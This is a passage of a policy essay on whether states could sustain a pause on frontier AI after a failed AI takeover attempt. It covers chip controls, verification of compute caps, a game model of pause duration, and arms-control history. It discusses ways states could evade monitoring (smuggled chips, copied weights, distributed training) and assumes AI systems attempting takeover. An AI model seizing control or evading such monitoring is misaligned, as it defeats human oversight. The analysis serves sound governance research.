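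Chip controls are the main American tool for slowing China's own research. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) calls a November 2026 rule the biggest technology control of President Trump's second term. The rule closes a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centers, and it requires licenses for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where exporters often divert chips. The Commerce Department then blacklisted seven entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

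Rhodium Group estimates that firm enforcement and an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would double the American advantage in computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Under the square-root rule, halving China's computing power would slow its own research by about 29 percent and add roughly two months to a 12-month catch-up time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a larger possible effect, with Chinese models as much as nine months behind as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take hold. Either effect would help, but neither would extend a pause from months to years.

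Limiting what Chinese laboratories can learn from American ones could achieve more for the same effort. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and is comparatively easy to fix. A pause would help if the leader stopped selling access to its best model, since nobody can distill a model they cannot query, but not if it only stopped research. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, points out that American firms also make training data and sell it to Chinese laboratories, and argues that existing law could stop the sales.

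The formula does not account for theft. Gan treats learning as gradual, but a spy who copied the weights of the leader's best model (the numbers that training produces) would close most of the gap in a day. If this happened in the first week of the pause, a 12-month catch-up time would be worthless. Protecting the weights should therefore come before almost any other measure. A halt could make this easier, because a switched-off model can be stored on a few offline machines instead of in many data centers. After a takeover attempt, a government might delete the model, which would prevent theft but also deprive safety researchers of the best evidence.

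### Trade threats and sabotage

Chip controls slow a rival whatever it does, so they give it no reason to stop. Simon Goldstein and Salib propose conditional pressure instead, in which the United States would threaten to restrict trade unless China joins a deal to slow AI. In the baseline game, a state gains 0.7 units by breaking a mutual pause. A trade penalty that was certain to exceed that gain would remove the temptation, and the United States could impose it without restarting its own dangerous systems. But the United States would have to detect the violation and keep the penalty in place despite Chinese retaliation.

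China has shown that it can retaliate. In October 2025 it threatened to regulate trade between other countries in goods that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, the metals used in much modern electronics. A former American deputy national security adviser told PBS that carrying out the threat would probably have caused a global recession. Both governments backed down and agreed to a truce. Trade pressure may well get China to negotiate, but an American president would have to accept similar pressure in return, possibly for as long as the limits lasted.

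The most drastic way to gain time is to threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025. A leader that had already stopped would have an advantage, because it would have no competing project for the rival to attack in return.

The timing of an attack would also matter. In the simple 12-month example, Gan's formula implies that stopping the follower's own research for three months adds only about 0.7 months to the time the leader can stop if it happens at the start, when the follower is mostly copying, but about 2.1 months if it happens after month nine. The leader would therefore gain most by waiting until the follower had nearly caught up, which is also when a failed attack would hurt it most. The benefit might be larger in practice, since the follower needs data centers for copying too.

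Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about hidden projects and escalation also apply to this plan. After a failed takeover attempt, the best tools for breaking into a rival's data centers would probably be the AI systems that the limits had just banned, so a government that relied on sabotage to protect its limits would have a strong reason to exempt its hackers.

### Whether buying time provokes a race

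One objection to measures that slow a rival is that they will make it race harder. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's drive to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. The Chinese experts who already see American calls for a slowdown as containment would persuade others more easily if those calls came with an embargo.

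There is good evidence that American pressure angers Beijing, but less evidence that it causes the race. According to Semafor, China responded mildly to new American tariffs but promised "all necessary measures" against proposed penalties for Chinese firms accused of distillation. But China's strategy of building its own chip supply long predates American restrictions, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Even when Washington decided to sell China better chips, Beijing signaled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's. Pressure also has not ruled out cooperation on safety. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward an incident hotline with China, and he wants to pursue coordination while keeping the export controls.

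The objection is strongest against sabotage, which a frightened government could easily mistake for the start of a war. It is weakest against better security at American laboratories, which deprives China of nothing it had a right to. For curbs on distillation, its strength depends on the type of curb. A company that blocks suspicious accounts is protecting its product, but sanctions on the firms behind those accounts are a public punishment, and Beijing has treated them as one.

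Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test of chip controls. If Washington takes a more commercial approach and sells China access to American computing power, the American advantage falls to 5 times by 2030 if Chinese chipmaking struggles, or 3 times if it succeeds. Under strict controls, the advantage is 17 times if Chinese chipmaking struggles and 5 times if it succeeds. Strict controls therefore leave the United States further ahead for any given level of Chinese success. But if strict controls caused Chinese chipmaking to succeed when it would otherwise have struggled, the advantage would be 5 times under either policy, and the United States would have angered China for no lasting gain.

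AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which Washington would let China buy chips but tie their quality to what Chinese factories could already make, to preserve a fixed advantage. That might reduce China's incentive to build a rival industry, but it would also strengthen China during a pause. Rhodium Group expects a muddled policy somewhere between strict controls and commercial sales. Even if strict controls drove China to build a rival industry, which is the worst case, this would happen too late to matter much to a government that needed to stop in 2027, because an embargo takes away chips immediately and new Chinese factories would take years to replace them.

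## What a state can verify about a rival, and how long a mutual pause can hold

A leading state can gain months by stopping alone. Limits that last for years require its rival to stop too, and the argument's second premise is that a state cannot confirm that its rival has stopped. The difficulty is partly technical, but even a rival that could prove its compliance might refuse because the proof would reveal too much.

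### Why states refuse inspections

States that distrust each other can still limit arms if each lets the other inspect, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections also reveal information that the inspecting state could use against the other. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal must therefore let monitors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible.

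Their model shows what determines how much monitoring a deal needs. In each period, a state that arms secretly succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, monitors detect the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out discounting and the small cost of arming, the state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG

S is the most that the other side can offer in return for compliance, and G is what the state would gain by arming successfully. Suppose G is four times S. Monitors must then catch a third of failed attempts if secret arming has a 10 percent chance of success per period, and three-quarters if it has a 20 percent chance. Faster technological progress raises the chance of success per period, so states have to watch each other more closely.

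The trade-off can defeat a deal even when the inspected state is complying. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure that the programs had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. A Chinese or American refusal to open a data center would be just as hard to interpret, because it might conceal a banned training run or protect model weights, customers' data and the work of intelligence agencies.

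How much an inspection reveals depends on what other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky where private firms run the sites and a free press already reports on the country. A government that responded to a takeover attempt by moving its AI companies into classified facilities would therefore make verification harder at the time it most needed verification.

### Is AI too hard to tell apart?

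Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and a close look exposes many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

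Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states could let inspectors into their power plants without revealing much else. Warships are easy to recognize, so intelligence services could check naval limits from outside. The technology behind cyber weapons, drones and space weapons is widely used, and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies in this "dead zone."

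Vaynman and Volpe put AI there too, and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges." Their reasoning is convincing for bans on particular military uses. The only difference between a program that finds diseased crops in aerial photographs and one that finds tanks may be their code and data, which no army wants to show a rival. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons.

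The reasoning is weaker for a cap on training runs, because a cap can apply whatever the model is for, so inspectors would need to know only how much computation took place. A military exemption would make purpose matter again, since a rival that noticed a large run in a classified facility would have to work out whether the exemption covered it. Such exemptions therefore make the remaining limits harder to check, as well as letting dangerous systems return.

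Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to restrict behavior than capabilities. For example, two governments could agree to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids and then watch for intrusions. They acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for an attack on one power station, but it is a poor safeguard against an AI system that might seize control on its second attempt.

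### What outsiders can see

AI activities range from almost impossible to hide to almost impossible to find. The table gives a rough ranking.

| Activity | Visibility from outside | How to check it | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers | High, because of their size and power use | Satellite images, visits | What the chips inside are doing |
| Chip stocks | Fairly high for new chips, lower for chips already sold | Factory records, counts, cameras | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
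| Large training runs | Low | Logs, sensors, rerunning samples of the work | A run spread over many sites |
| Algorithm research | Low | Interviews, whistleblowers, spies | Ideas that need few chips to test |
| Small or hidden clusters | Very low | Purchase records, spies | Modifying or running a copied model |
| Copied weights | Almost none | Strict security at known sites | Copies made before inspections began |

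Verification proposals concentrate on computing power because it is physical and countable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, use and location of computing power among what inspectors could verify now or soon. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centers. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors would have few producers to watch, while developers are learning to train one model across many buildings.

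Copied weights are among the hardest things for a state to detect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. This matters especially after a takeover attempt, because the dangerous model would already exist. A cap on new training runs would not affect copies of it, so governments would also have to control who runs existing models, which is much harder to verify.

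### What inspectors could use now

Physical inspections could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the other methods they reviewed in 2024 needed years of development, but they argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Two frightened governments could therefore start with inspectors and cameras and switch to less intrusive tools later, but the methods available first tend to expose the most information.

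Counting chips does not show what the chips are used for. One solution is compute accounting, in which a data center logs every job and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. Inspectors could check the log by rerunning a random sample of jobs. If 1 percent of the logged jobs were false, rerunning 300 would have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. But the reruns require computers that both sides trust not to leak the work.

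Another solution is to restrict how quickly data can move between groups of chips. Answering users' questions requires little data transfer between groups, whereas training a large model across many groups requires exchanging huge updates. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. Scher and Thiergart think such a restriction would need only minor changes to existing hardware and no access to anyone's code. However, training methods that exchange less data would make the restriction less effective.

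Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Any one of them, fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself:

- Security features inside chips keep a reliable record of what the chips ran.
- Network taps intercept data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors measure signals such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the activity.
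- Whistleblower programs protect and reward staff who report violations.
- Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies gather evidence by spying.

The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but they depend on how many people a secret project employs and how loyal they are. Inspectors' work could get harder as AI takes over more of the research, because a project with 50 trusted officers has fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 2,000 engineers. A determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers solve a long list of problems. By 2026 some of that work had reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with rerunning work on a single rack of Nvidia chips,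 whereas a large data center has thousands of racks.

Combining several imperfect layers of verification can raise the chance of detection. If three independent layers each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66 percent chance. But a state hiding a project would try to defeat all of them at once, for instance by putting smuggled chips on a military base and staffing the site with officers.

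A more ambitious idea is to attach a security processor to every AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done and block banned work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Getting rivals to trust it may take longer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that people have suspected the NSA of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two disagreed.

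Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. That might well deter a state that needed thousands of unmonitored chips for a training run. But stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, which would have a 0.1 percent chance of being in the sample.

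### Thresholds that loosen with time

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and runs above 10²² must be approved and monitored. The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. The treaty also forbids anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in total) outside monitored facilities. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s would take two to four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

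A fixed threshold becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without seeking permission. After two years, the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in about three to five months.

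The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and would track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would also restrict medium-sized training runs to approved methods, so that using a new algorithm would be evidence of a violation. Even so, verification would start with counting chips and depend more each year on knowing what researchers were thinking about.

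Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, also combines chip tracking with efforts to slow algorithmic progress. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, chip buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt the chips' work at any time.

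A halt switch could shorten the response to cheating from months to minutes. It would also let a rival switch off a country's data centers during a crisis over Taiwan, so it could make both governments less secure. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce this danger but slow the response. The switch also would not stop a secret project running on undeclared chips.

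### How much monitoring a pause needs

Even weak verification can discourage cheating. In Gan's game, both states advance if there is no monitoring. Suppose instead that they agree to pause and pay for monitoring. If one of them cheats, the monitoring produces an average of m findings a month. This evidence helps only if it arrives within the response window of w months, which has probability 1 − e^(−mw).

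As before, C, T and R are the payoffs from a mutual pause, an unanswered breakout and a race. Since a cheater caught in time ends up in a race, keeping to the pause is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw))R + e^(−mw)T

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)]

With Gan's baseline payoffs of 3.2 for a breakout, 2.5 for a mutual pause and 1.0 for a race, ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383. If the window is 12 months, deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. A 32 percent chance of getting caught in time is then enough to deter a cheater, who would lose 1.5 units if caught and gain only 0.7 otherwise.

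Monitoring also has a price. If each state pays η for each unit of m, the pause is worth joining only if C − ηm is at least R. The most that a state will pay for is therefore

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Gan sets η at 27, which gives a maximum of about 0.056 findings a month. A pause can hold only if this maximum is at least as high as the minimum needed for deterrence. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5, or 6.89 months. If it is shorter, the burden of deterring a breakout outweighs the value of the pause.

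A government that had just survived a takeover attempt might want more than deterrence. Even if both states bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, a breakout attempted with a 12-month window would still succeed 51 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about 3.5 times as much monitoring. The pause would hold because neither side wanted to cheat, but a leader who misjudged the odds could still break it and win.

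Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, while Coe and Vaynman treat the inspection budget as negligible and count only the secrets that inspections expose. A real government would care about both, so it would probably accept less monitoring than Gan's example allows.

### Why the response window shrinks

During a mutual pause, the capability gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every year under the square-root rule. If the follower starts cheating after one year, its own research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start of the pause.

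In the simple catch-up formula for a halted leader, doubling the follower's own research speed cuts a 12-month catch-up time to about 8.2 months, and quadrupling it cuts the time to about 5.1. Each doubling cuts the time by less than half because extra chips do not speed up the follower's learning from the leader's existing work. In Gan's full model, where better models also accelerate research, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

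If the leader can restart immediately, its response window equals the follower's catch-up time, which drops below the required 6.89 months at month 18.9. At month 18, the pause is worth 1.04 to each state after monitoring costs, barely more than the 1.0 each would get from racing. At month 24 it would be worth only 0.70, so both would refuse to pay for monitoring, even though neither has cheated and the follower is no closer to the leader than on the first day.

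If a treaty's inspection standards are fixed, they could become inadequate as the pause continues. Inspectors who take ten months to detect a secret program would be fast enough at the start of the pause. If the follower started such a program a year later, it would overtake the leader before inspectors detected the program.

The window shrinks in this model because chip stocks grow. If the stocks stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months, which is a good reason for a treaty to limit chip production as well as training. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows existing chips to remain in use, and they acknowledge that a country could therefore quit and move fast. They also considered a stricter version in which governments would dismantle the chips and their supply chain. Rebuilding might then take a decade or more.

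Unmonitored algorithm research could shorten the pause in this example by more than a third. Under Gan's assumption, computing power grows fourfold each year. If better algorithms also tripled what each chip could do each year, effective computing power would grow twelvefold annually, doubling about every 3.3 months. Gan finds that if computing power doubles every three months, the pause holds only until month 10.9.

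### What makes a pause last longer

Gan varies the inputs to see how much the end date moves. The window at the start allows for any delay in restarting.

| Change to the example | Window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.8 | Cannot start |
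| Restarting takes two months | 10.0 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 12.0 | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace instead of 13% | 9.1 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace | 7.6 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Follower has equal computing power but is six months behind | 4.4 | 6.9 | Cannot start |
| States are equal in both, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.9 | 12.4 |

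The rows on the follower's own research are the most worrying for a deal between the United States and China. If China's own research runs at 33 to 38 percent of the American pace, as estimated earlier, the pause in the example would end between month 2.5 and month 8 instead of at month 18.9. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that halving the cost of monitoring would let the same pause last roughly 18 to 25 months.

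If the two countries are equally capable, a cheater has no gap to close, so a secret advance puts it ahead immediately. Whether a pause can hold then depends on how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, no pause can hold at the baseline monitoring cost.

Matched safety research helps by making a mutual pause more valuable. In Gan's illustration, it lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Both states then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay for more monitoring. Verifying the safety program would add to the cost of monitoring, but the pause would still last longer if that cost rose by less than 27 percent.

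Fairer terms can also extend a pause. If the leader expects 55 percent of the strategic control instead of half, the follower has less reason to cooperate and the pause ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects only 45 percent, the pause can last until month 25.7. These results give some support to Salib's view that China would not accept permanent second place, and suggest that an American government might have to give up part of its advantage to get a longer pause.

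These dates all depend on illustrative inputs, including the assumed monitoring cost, and are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. With the much higher risks from Gan's development scenario, the pause holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also leaves out the false alarms that a real inspectorate would produce.

The game also treats being overtaken as decisive, which may be too pessimistic. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a 36-month pause, the follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. In that case, a breakout is dangerous only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important, such as disabling the leader's data centers.

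### Whether cheating leaves time to respond

A supporter of arms control could object that this standard is too high. States have often accepted imperfect verification because they expected to have time to respond. Gan cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that distinguished detecting a violation from judging its military significance and having countermeasures ready in time. For eight of the technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied, states agreed to limits without any cooperative monitoring. An analysis in War on the Rocks adds that arms control is possible even in tense periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

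How much undetected cheating a state can tolerate depends on how much advantage one violation would give its rival. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already has 100. AI limits could work similarly. If both countries kept good permitted models for cyber defense and intelligence, a rival's secret model would give it a smaller advantage than if both had given up AI entirely.

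Governments sometimes make deals with rivals they expect to deceive them. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead these governments to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Governments that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose lighter monitoring. The United States and China would probably need intensive verification for an AI agreement, since each already suspects the other of using talk of safety to get ahead.

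But a finding is useful only if a government acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper skeptical of arms control, argues that the United States is reluctant to confront violations and keeps to the "spirit" of agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Detection can also be slow, as it was when the Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons ban for years. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the pause by eight months. A cabinet could easily spend two months arguing about whether an unexplained rise in a data center's power use came from a secret training run or a faulty cooling system.

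A state could prepare to respond quickly by keeping its staff and chips ready and agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger a restart. Letting inspectors watch these preparations would make them look less like a breakout, but would also show the rival how fast the state could move.

Inspectors would probably have enough time at first to detect large new training runs, because a secret run would need thousands of chips for months and inspectors could start counting chips immediately. With intrusive inspections, the second premise could be false for a cap on training during the first several months of a pause, and perhaps for a year or two if monitoring became cheap. Keeping it false would become harder as chips and algorithms improved.

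A rival has little or no time to react when the violation consists of running a model that already exists. An intelligence agency could copy the weights, put them on a small cluster and start looking for flaws in foreign software within days. The NSA adopted Mythos almost as quickly, and that was a new model. A rival might never find out, or might learn of it only from an attack. The second premise is very likely true for these uses, which include the cyber capabilities that a state would want back first.

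Governments could put the cap on training and the ban on using existing models in separate agreements. If a single treaty covered both, a suspicious cyberattack might end the cap, even though inspectors could still confirm that both countries were observing it. With separate agreements, the cap could survive even if the ban failed. But some of the systems that had frightened governments into acting might still be running in secret.

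## What states did with earlier limits on weapons and dangerous research

The Soviet Union kept a banned biological weapons program running for about two decades, and other governments learned its true size only from defectors. This is one of six episodes in which governments gave up a dangerous capability or promised to. The dates of these limits come from the historical record, unlike the end dates in Gan's model, which depend on assumed inputs. Accidents helped bring about three of the six limits, which makes those three the closest precedents for limits after a failed takeover attempt.

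The table has more than six rows because states limited nuclear testing several times and the two superpowers treated the biological weapons ban very differently.

| Limit | Began | Ended or first broken | Duration as of December 2026 | Who moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on nuclear tests | November 1958 | September 1961 | 34 months | Soviet Union |
| American, British and Soviet (now Russian) ban on tests in the air, under water and in space | 1963 | No known breach | 63 years so far | Nobody |
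| American halt to all nuclear test explosions | 1992 | No known breach | 34 years so far | Nobody |
| American renunciation of biological weapons | November 1969 | Small CIA toxin stock kept from the start | 57 years so far, apart from that stock | CIA |
| Soviet promise not to have biological weapons | 1972 | From the start | Never kept | Soviet Union |
| End of American airborne nuclear alert | January 1968 | October 1969, for a few days | 21 months until a secret exception; no regular flights since | United States |
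| American funding pause on gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months, with earlier exemptions | United States |
| Mine ban in five states bordering Russia | 2003 to 2012 | December 2025 to February 2026 | 13 to 22 years | Baltic states |
| Non-use of gas between the European powers | September 1939 | No large-scale breach | 68 months, the whole war in Europe | Nobody |

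### Nuclear testing

In early 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, in a test known as Castle Bravo. The bomb was about 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and probably contributed to one crew member's death.

The tests continued for more than four years despite the outcry. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a divided American government. President Eisenhower was interested in a halt, but the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials insisted that testing kept the United States ahead. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere.

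The Soviet Union was the first to stop testing nuclear weapons, and its announcement in March 1958 put the United States under great pressure to follow. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect nine-tenths of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did too. All three then hurried through a last round of tests.

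The nuclear testing moratorium had no treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 the United States declared itself free to test again but promised to give notice first. A few days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, pledged not to test unless Western countries did. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb the following month.

Negotiators in Geneva could not agree on how to verify a permanent test ban. In the early 1960s the United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union usually offered three. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes Soviet resistance partly to fear that spies would expose exaggerated claims about Soviet weapons. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position," which fits Coe and Vaynman's account of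 why states refuse inspections.

On August 31, 1961, less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall began to go up, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear tests. It began the next day and exploded about 45 weapons in 65 days, far too many to have organized at short notice. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, it could start quickly at the Nevada site, but only with low-yield tests. The United States had taken apart much of what it needed for larger tests, and President Kennedy waited until the following April to resume atmospheric tests.

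Better detection of explosions would not have saved this moratorium, because the Soviet Union hid only its preparations for testing and then left openly. An AI pause could end the same way if a government assembled the staff, chips and plans for a restart while obeying every limit that inspectors could check.

After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear test ban more than before, but they still could not agree on inspections. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty that didn't require any. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved it only after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. Burr and Montford credit the treaty with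 a major improvement in public health but point out that it made underground tests routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but neither superpower resumed atmospheric tests.

A 1996 treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, but it has not entered into force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Still, the United States has not tested since 1992, and China stopped in 1996 after far fewer tests than the United States had conducted. This is some evidence against Salib's view that China would reject a freeze that left it behind, although China may have thought its arsenal could already deter an attack.

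Doubts about compliance are now straining this restraint, much as the second premise would predict. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small secret test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) notes that the seismic data are inconclusive and that short-notice inspections will not be available until the treaty enters into force. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis." China and Russia deny having tested. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief as warning that a resumption could trigger "reciprocal tests and an arms race."

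So far the uncertainty has led to more monitoring and no known American nuclear explosions. In September the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). China proposed that it and the United States visit each other's nuclear sites, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The United States also has a selfish reason not to resume testing. It has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, and the experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect that if it resumed, other countries would do the same and use the tests to catch up.

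### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. Protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn attention to chemical and biological warfare, as had the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial in 1968. Officials reviewing the weapons found germs slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, which made them more useful to poor countries than to a superpower. The army destroyed its stocks by 1973 but continued its defensive research.

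The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own program, partly under cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet officials had not believed Nixon's announcement. They could not check it, and even if they had believed it, they could have learned little about American intentions because the United States had given up so little.

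In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Of these events, the accident is probably the closest to a dangerous AI system escaping from a government laboratory, and it did not stop the Soviet biological weapons program. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. Anthrax production moved to Kazakhstan, and the program continued until 1992, when President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility for the outbreak and banned further offensive work. Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had stopped.

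The American government did not go back to biological weapons when it suspected Soviet cheating, or when defectors described the scale of the Soviet program from 1989 onward. This is the best example of a state keeping a limit after learning that its rival had ignored it. But the United States was giving up very little, because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

The United States had smaller lapses. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite Nixon's orders. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret American projects that included building a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described the projects as defensive work, which the convention allows.

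### Bombers on airborne alert

The American air force continued its flights with hydrogen bombs after the 1961 crash in North Carolina. In January 1966 another bomber collided with a tanker aircraft above the Spanish village of Palomares. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's four bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium over farmland. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to end the flights because they were expensive and missiles had made them less necessary. The generals objected, and the two sides compromised on a smaller force of four armed aircraft a day.

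On January 21, 1968, one of these bombers crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland and spread more plutonium. The air force stopped the armed flights within about a day, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, and neither side inspected the other. Two days after the crash, North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, but even then the air force did not resume the regular flights.

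Palomares and Thule were similar accidents, but only the second ended the armed bomber flights. By 1968 missiles had taken over more of the bombers' job, and McNamara had already argued within the government against the flights. The air force also kept other bombers armed and ready on runways until 1991. Ending the flights meant giving up one way of protecting the bombers from a surprise attack, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the bombers.

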